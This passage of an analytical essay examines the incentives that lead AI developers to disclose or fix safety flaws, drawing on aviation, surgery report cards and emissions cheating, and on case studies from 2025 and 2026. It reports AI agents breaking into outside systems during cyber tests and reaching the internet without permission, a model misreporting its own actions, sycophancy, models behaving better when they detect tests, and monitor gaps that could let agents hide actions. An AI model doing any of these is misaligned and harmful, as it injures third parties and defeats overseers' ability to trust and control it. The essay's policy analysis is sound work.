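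The format of a test can also hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59 percent on a test of solving virology laboratory problems, using a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, which designed the test, later asked both models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI may not have intended to hide the difference, because SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out.

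A more recent assessment found that the problem persisted. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises a review of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) by a research centre on AI safety. Outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest results, partly because they depend on Anthropic's own testing software. Britain's AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. The reviewers complain that Anthropic put this and other setbacks under a reassuring headline. Anthropic did still publish the result, so a careful reader could find it. The reviewers found similar weaknesses in the reports from OpenAI and Google.

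Developers sometimes revise their own safety assessments to report more risk. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after incidents in its cyber tests. It had already disclosed those incidents, so keeping the old rating would have been hard to defend.

Standard forms help only if developers fill them in. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined 461,181 model descriptions on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can share AI models. Only 14 percent had a section on risks, and about 85 percent of those sections contained nothing substantive, mostly because the uploader hadn't filled in the template. Only about 2 percent of all the descriptions therefore gave any real account of the risks. A completed form can also mislead. *Evaluation Cards*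 (2026), which proposes a score for how fully developers document their tests, warns that developers might present a high score as proof that the tests were good.

### Whistleblowers

Employees who know about a result can still report it if the developer hides it. Suppose 20 people know about the hypothetical developer's fraud flaw, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 33 percent, which is above the 25 percent threshold at which the developer fixes the flaw. If only five people know, the chance is 10 percent and the developer ships without fixing it.

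Legal protection makes each employee more likely to speak out, but a company can reduce its exposure by telling fewer people about a safety finding. Sattizahn says Meta isolated research it considered sensitive. Such secrecy also makes an engineer who could fix a flaw less likely to hear about it.

To keep information moving inside the company, California's SB 53 bans retaliation and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who makes a report monthly updates on their response. Because the law's protections focus on catastrophic risks, an engineer who discovers that a model helps with ordinary fraud would have to rely on older, more general laws.

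A government could also pay whistleblowers. The SEC gives them 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1m. The same percentages would achieve little under SB 53, whose maximum fine is $1m. The largest reward would be $300,000, which is probably less than a senior researcher at a frontier developer earns in a year, and reporting could end that researcher's career there.

### Confidential reporting

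The aviation industry has found a way to get people to report their own mistakes. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had almost hit the same mountain six weeks earlier, and United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes the names and circulates the lessons. If someone reports an accidental violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty, except in cases involving crimes or accidents. NASA runs the system because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences.

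*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes something similar for AI. Developers would report test results, accidents and near misses to governments, independent experts and one another. The public AI Incident Database covers harm that has already happened, so it leaves out near misses. Only developers that contributed reports would receive those of other developers, which would give each developer a reason to take part. Some of the paper's contributors work at Google DeepMind, which would be sending and receiving these reports.

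The main drawback of confidential reporting, as with California's incident reports, is that it removes public pressure on the developer. A confidential finding only provides information unless someone who receives it can penalise the developer. Losing public pressure matters less in aviation, where pilots may die if they ignore a danger and the FAA can ground an aircraft. A developer whose model endangers strangers has a weaker reason than a pilot to act on what it learns.

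Software security offers a compromise. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in software from Google and other companies, tells the maker privately and normally publishes after 90 days if the maker hasn't fixed the problem. The deadline gives the company time to fix the flaw while keeping some public pressure on it. Applying such a deadline to an AI flaw that nobody knows how to fix would be dangerous, because publishing the details would mostly help attackers.

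### Surgeons, diesel cars and AI models

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the death rates of heart surgeons' patients. A surgeon can lower this rate without operating any better by turning away the sickest patients. If 4 of 100 patients would die, and 3 of those 4 are among the 10 sickest, turning those 10 away cuts the rate from 4 percent to 1.1 percent. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon can see signs of danger that are missing from the official data.

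New York's adjusted death rate after bypass surgery fell by 41 percent between 1989 and 1992, but this counted only patients who had the operation. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove et al., 2003) used national data on elderly patients who might need heart surgery, including those who never got it, to compare the two states with report cards to the rest of the country. It found that surgeons had shifted towards healthier patients. The report cards also helped to match patients with suitable hospitals, but overall, costs rose and patients did worse, especially the sickest. The paper concluded that the policy had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

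Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the difference by driving cars with measuring equipment on board. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, when American regulators were threatening to withhold approval of its next models.

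An AI model can come to behave like those cars without its developer intending it. Training rewards good behaviour in situations that resemble tests, and a capable model may learn to tell these from real use. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that models covertly broke rules less often when they reasoned that they were being tested. The *International AI Safety Report*, published by a large group of experts in February 2026, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

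A good result is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. The developer has little incentive to investigate, because it can publish a favourable finding even if the model behaves well only in tests.

### Comparing the remedies

Surprise tests make it harder for developers to tune a model to the test. An outsider can test a released model through an ordinary customer account, much as the West Virginia researchers tested the cars on the road. This would expose a developer that had prepared a special version for its auditors. The method works less well if the model can recognise artificial requests, and it doesn't work for models that the company uses only internally.

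Using several tests also helps, because tuning a model to ten tests is harder than tuning it to one. But more tests give the developer more results to choose from. If a dangerous model has a 20 percent chance of looking safe on any one of ten independent tests, it has an 89 percent chance of looking safe on at least one. The developer should therefore have to name its tests and define what counts as dangerous in advance, then publish every result. The Future of Life Institute points out that leading developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, which lets developers decide what counts as dangerous after they have seen the score.

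Neither remedy makes a developer report a flaw that only it has found. For that, a regulator can punish concealment more heavily than the flaw, or be lenient with developers that report themselves. Suppose the normal fine for a certain flaw is $100m, and the regulator has a 10 percent chance of discovering a flaw that nobody reports. A developer whose model has the flaw can expect to pay:

| Rule | If it finds and reports the flaw | If it finds and hides the flaw | If it never tests |
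|---|---|---|---|
| $100m in every case | $100m | $10m | $10m |
| The same, plus $1bn for concealment | $100m | $110m | $10m |
| $20m if it reports itself; otherwise $100m, plus $200m for concealment | $20m | $30m | $10m |
| The same, plus $15m for skipping a required test | $20m | $30m | $25m |

Leniency makes a credible penalty for concealment much easier to design. Without it, the extra fine has to exceed $900m before reporting is cheaper than hiding. With it, anything above $100m is enough. But in the first three cases the developer pays least if it never tests, so leniency has to come with a duty to test. (The last row assumes that the regulator always notices a missing test.)

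Leniency also weakens the incentive to avoid the flaw. The Environmental Protection Agency limits this problem in its policy for companies that discover their own violations. It reduces or waives the punitive part of the fine if they report promptly and repair the damage, but it can still take back what they gained by breaking the rule. Violations that caused serious harm don't qualify.

Price-fixing cases suggest that leniency can greatly increase reporting. The US Justice Department received about one application for leniency a year until 1993, when it offered much more certain protection to the first company to confess. Applications then rose to about one a month. Each member of a cartel has to worry that another will confess first, but a developer hiding its own flaw has no partner who might do so. Its employees could create the same pressure if the regulator withdrew the offer of leniency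 as soon as one of them reported the flaw.

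## What moved developers in the incidents of 2025 and 2026

Companies rarely volunteer a public response when their AI systems cause harm. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which contributors and editors compile mainly from news reports. Since 2023 the editors have tagged reports that contain an official response from the company that built or ran the system. By March 2025 they had tagged 163 reports, covering 48 of the 962 incidents (5 percent).

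Even the 5 percent figure is too high, because Richards and colleagues read the tagged reports and found that 97 percent did not meet the database's own definition of a response. Some described what victims, parents or legislators had done. In others, a company had only answered a journalist, often by blaming a customer or a supplier. Only five reports contained a statement the company had volunteered, such as Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its launch. These companies promised to learn from the failure but did not explain what they would do differently.

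Companies were no more likely to respond when they were widely known to be responsible. Companies that both built and ran the system accounted for 45 percent of all incidents, but only 33 percent of those with a tagged response. The law and the identity of the victim seem to have mattered more. Seven of the incidents with responses involved users harmed by a company's own system. In three of them, authorities held the company to account, for instance under existing trading or data laws. In the other four, the company mostly issued a statement or temporarily switched off a feature. Microsoft published a blog post after Tay offended users, but it opened an investigation within a month when another of its systems harmed an organisation. Richards and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

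The database mostly covers surprising events that reached the English-language press, and a company can repair a product without announcing it. The 5 percent therefore measures public acknowledgement rather than repairs. Even so, such a low figure calls for caution about the cases below, which are well known largely because the developer did something. They may help explain why a developer acted, but they can't be used to estimate how often developers act.

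### The over-flattering chatbot

On April 25, 2025 (Georgetown Law, *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI*), OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised almost any idea, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that it even supported delusions and destructive plans. Altman acknowledged the problem that weekend (Neowin, *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*). Late on April 29, four days after the release, OpenAI announced that it had gone back to an earlier version.

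In a post-mortem on May 2, OpenAI admitted that before the release, some of its expert testers had thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. It went ahead because its other tests and a trial with users looked good. The same observation led OpenAI to withdraw the release once thousands of people could make it themselves. The blogger Willison (2025) had also heard from several journalists who wanted to write about the problem.

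OpenAI most likely removed the flaw because of its customers. The flaw annoyed users and endangered some of them, which gave the company a commercial reason to act. The repair was also easy, because OpenAI could return to the earlier version. Fear of damages is a less plausible motive, since the Raines did not sue until four months later.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when training models. In its post-mortem, OpenAI concluded that it should test for behaviour problems as it does for other safety risks, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025). Those changes would have taken more resources than the withdrawal, and outsiders could not easily check them.

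### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's August technical report lists several earlier warnings. Around May 26, one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. On July 5 OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. It took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and told the software's maker. It resumed cyber testing on July 7.

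The agents were back on the internet the next day, and attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It went to the police and disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 20, OpenAI linked the attack to its test, told Hugging Face and stopped the test, and it disclosed this publicly a day later.

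OpenAI then made much larger sacrifices. On July 25 it stopped all work on the research model that had done most of the damage. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good results, for its latest models intended for release. The company also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause and the extra safety work had pushed back the release of OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, by some weeks. The new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of the computing it covers.

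OpenAI stopped the test 55 days after its team first noticed the problem, but less than a day after linking its agents to an outside victim. By then it could hardly have kept the matter secret, because Hugging Face's investigators had already come across the name of an OpenAI server, so p in the inequality had risen from a small number to nearly 1.

But the finding had also become much more serious. In May, agents had broken OpenAI's rules on internet access, and by July 20 they had broken into another company. A developer that cared only about preventing harm would also have reacted more strongly to the second discovery. Some of the delay was probably due to inattention. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand in early July what the agents' activity meant, and it admits that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

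Concern inside OpenAI may have contributed to the longer pause. In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the technology executive Dan Shipper says that researchers were worried because the problem was older and more widespread than they had thought. He doesn't work at OpenAI, so his account is second-hand.

Developers also faced the threat of government action. Rep. Ted Lieu's office lists an AI Kill Switch Act among the measures under discussion in Congress. In late August Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The pause was already over by then, so the subpoena can't have caused it, though OpenAI might have expected something similar.

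### Anthropic's tests

On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed a similar problem. Its models had broken into three outside organisations during cyber tests that went back to April. On August 31, Anthropic announced that it had halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

As far as is known, no outside body ordered this. The dates suggest that OpenAI's embarrassment led Anthropic to search its own records, or to publish what it already had. Either way, one company's incident would have influenced another with little effort, much as press releases about one employer improved safety at neighbouring employers. Axios reports that Britain's AI Security Institute also documented 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during cyber tests, most of them involving Anthropic's Mythos 5.

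Anthropic was approaching its share listing, and shareholders could have brought claims if someone else had discovered a breach after the sale. That gave the company a reason to disclose the breaches early. The listing is a weaker explanation for why it also stopped training, since stopping could have slowed the growth that investors were about to pay for.

### The second pause at OpenAI

In September, one of OpenAI's research models got limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI decided on the pause hours after its September 25 disclosure of other incidents, in which its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching American government websites.

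The dates suggest that OpenAI paused because of its own discovery, although that order of events makes the pause look like a response to bad publicity. OpenAI resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause therefore started around September 20, before the disclosure, unless OpenAI counted from an earlier, narrower stop. (NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to September 2, which may be a misprint for September 20.) The memory of July probably also made the company quicker to act.

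OpenAI used the pause to cut frontier training off from the internet, and had teams of agents look for ways out. The agents found several, which OpenAI says it repaired before resuming. It had promised to restart only when it was confident in its safeguards, but it was the sole judge of that, and it announced the restart on October 23, three weeks after training had resumed. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI safety, published weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

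### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved model planned for October. In internal tests the model had sometimes misreported what it had done, and had gone beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

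This may be the best example of a developer acting out of its own concern. OpenAI had the finding first, and no outsider is known to have discovered it before the decision. The company also gave up a valuable model, which wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and was better at handling complex work alone.

However, OpenAI gave up less than it seems. It still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will use the same base model for later versions, so it lost only some months of sales and part of the training. The flaw would also have bothered customers, because a company that lets an agent handle its accounts needs to know what the agent did. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to hold the model back, even if it cared nothing about outsiders.

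OpenAI was under unusually strong outside pressure that week. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. Launching a deceptive agent in October would have been risky for any developer in that position. OpenAI has not said when it first saw the test results or when it made the decision.

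### Findings that had less effect

GPT-6 Astra reached customers. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its safety framework. It slowed the model's development. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company told the administration voluntarily. OpenAI's commitment to have safeguards during development at this level may have influenced its decision to slow down.

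OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed the Critical rating and argued that the company's safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later but restricted its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group. Astra had refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56 percent of the time and Astra never did.

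The result of zero is encouraging, but Astra may have recognised the test. OpenAI also relies on software that checks Astra's written reasoning for signs of unauthorised behaviour. That reasoning had reportedly become harder to monitor than in earlier models, and *Path to Astra* does not include a measurement of how readable it is. A developer can easily tolerate a loss of readability, because it doesn't directly harm customers or give journalists a victim to write about, and the obvious remedy, retraining the model, is expensive. The Critical rating, by contrast, triggered a written rule. OpenAI was delayed by several weeks and had to do a good deal of extra security work, but it did not have to give up the product.

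OpenAI's agents also broke into the system of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI reportedly knew about this in August and told the Australian government on September 10, 10 to 40 days later. It had told Hugging Face within a day.

The contrast fits the view that exposure pushes developers to disclose, since Hugging Face had already gone public, while the Australian authorities do not seem to have been pressing OpenAI for an answer. But OpenAI was searching the records of millions of past agent runs, and may simply have needed time to confirm what had happened before alarming a government. Even so, an early warning would have been more useful than waiting for a complete account, because a victim can't protect itself from a breach it doesn't know about.

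### The cases compared

| Case | Who knew first | What the developer could lose | What it did | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-flattering GPT-4o, April 2025 | Some OpenAI testers, then users | Users and its reputation | Withdrew the update | 4 days from release |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI saw early signs; Hugging Face caught the attack | Lawsuits, new laws, business customers | Stopped the test, then paused some training for two weeks | 55 days from the first signs to stopping the test; under a day from identifying the victim |
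| Anthropic's breaches during tests, from April 2026 | Not clear | Customers' trust and a smooth share listing | Halted outside cyber tests and some training | Announced 32 days after the disclosure |
| GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, August 2026 | OpenAI | Its credibility, if it ignored its own framework | Added safeguards, restricted some uses and released the model | 27 days from the warning to release |
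| Medicare access, reported September 2026 | OpenAI | Trust of a foreign government | Told the government | 10 to 40 days |
| Research model reaches the internet, September 2026 | OpenAI | A second scandal within three months | Paused training and removed internet access | Apparently within a day; the pause lasted 11 days |
| Deceptive GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | Business customers; political and legal trouble | Cancelled the release but kept the base model | Not disclosed |

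The desire to keep customers could have been enough to make OpenAI withdraw GPT-4o's update and perhaps cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, because both flaws made the product worse. It is a poor explanation for the training pauses, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran inside OpenAI and did not affect customers' data or services.

Regulators imposed none of these measures directly. In 2026, they could at most have made OpenAI and Anthropic fear what would come next. In the Grok case, by contrast, two governments had blocked the chatbot before X tightened its restrictions.

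The effect of the coming share listings is harder to assess. Both companies were preparing to sell shares in the summer of 2026, which gave them more to lose from a scandal but also more reason to show growth. Because a listing can explain a pause or a release equally well, neither is evidence that the listings affected the companies' decisions.

### What would settle the question

So much happened in the summer of 2026 that a developer's decision, whatever its cause, would probably have come soon after some kind of pressure. Suppose ten hostile events, such as a subpoena or a damaging story, fell at random in the 74 days between Hugging Face's disclosure and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. An unrelated decision would still have about a 63 percent chance of coming within a week after one of them.

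Dates are more useful for ruling out explanations than for confirming them. A cause has to come before its effect, so the date the September pause began matters more than the date the press heard about it. Even this is not conclusive, because a developer can act on pressure it expects.

As with the product changes after the chatbot lawsuits, internal records would be better evidence than dates. If the people who stopped the test on July 20 had been trying to stop it since June and wrote mainly about the danger, that would support the explanation that the developer acted out of its own concern. If they wrote mainly about what Hugging Face was going to reveal, that would support the explanation that it acted because of exposure. The answer may be in the documents that state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve, although executives who expect a subpoena choose their words carefully.

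OpenAI may already have the data for a fairer comparison. Since July it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. For each one, it should know when it discovered the activity, how serious it was, when it told the victim and whether the victim had already noticed. If OpenAI took a day or two to tell victims who had already noticed, but several weeks to tell equally affected victims who had not, exposure would be the more likely reason for its speed. If it told both groups equally quickly, the Medicare delay would look like an exception.

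From January 2027, researchers could use New York's reporting rule for another test. They could compare incidents just serious enough to fall under the 72-hour deadline with slightly milder ones, as Johnson did with workplace fines just above and below the threshold for a press release. They would also need developers' records of the milder incidents, which no law requires developers to publish.
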